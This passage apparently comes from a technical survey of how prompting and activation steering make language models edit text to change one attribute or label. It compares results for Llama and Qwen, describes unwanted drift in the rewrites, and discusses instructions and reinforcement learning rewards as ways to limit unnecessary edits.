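Large models can make fairly small edits that change the label, without a search or access to their activations, but smaller models often cannot. With the basic prompt, the 1-billion-parameter Llama changed the label in only 3 per cent of cases.

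Listing the words first brings prompting closer to the word-selection methods described earlier. Compared with the basic prompt, it made the edits smaller in both large models. The edits were also more successful in Llama but less successful in Qwen. Even with this prompt, about 40 per cent of the edits fell outside the marked evidence. Some of those may have been necessary for grammar or consistency, but others were probably drift. Each model also judged its own edits, so a reader might not agree with a changed label.

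### Which drift prompting shares with steering

When prompted or steered models change one attribute of a text, they tend to change others that usually occur with it. Chang and colleagues found that difficulty and formality were linked even without a steering vector, so removing formality from a vector might not be enough to keep it out of the rewrite. Both kinds of model also rewrite the whole text, so any detail can change.

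Very strong steering makes the text repetitive and loses the source. Prompting avoids both problems, but the earlier tests on authorship and summaries suggest that this advantage shrinks when steering is moderate.

Instructions worked best when they named what had to stay and the necessary change was small, as in code repair. A general warning not to change anything else did little to separate linked attributes. Reinforcement learning reduced unnecessary edits when the reward penalised them, but the evidence so far comes from code. A similar reward for prose would need a reliable measure of lost content, and Kaliutau's results suggest that a model judge would need at least a checklist to provide one.
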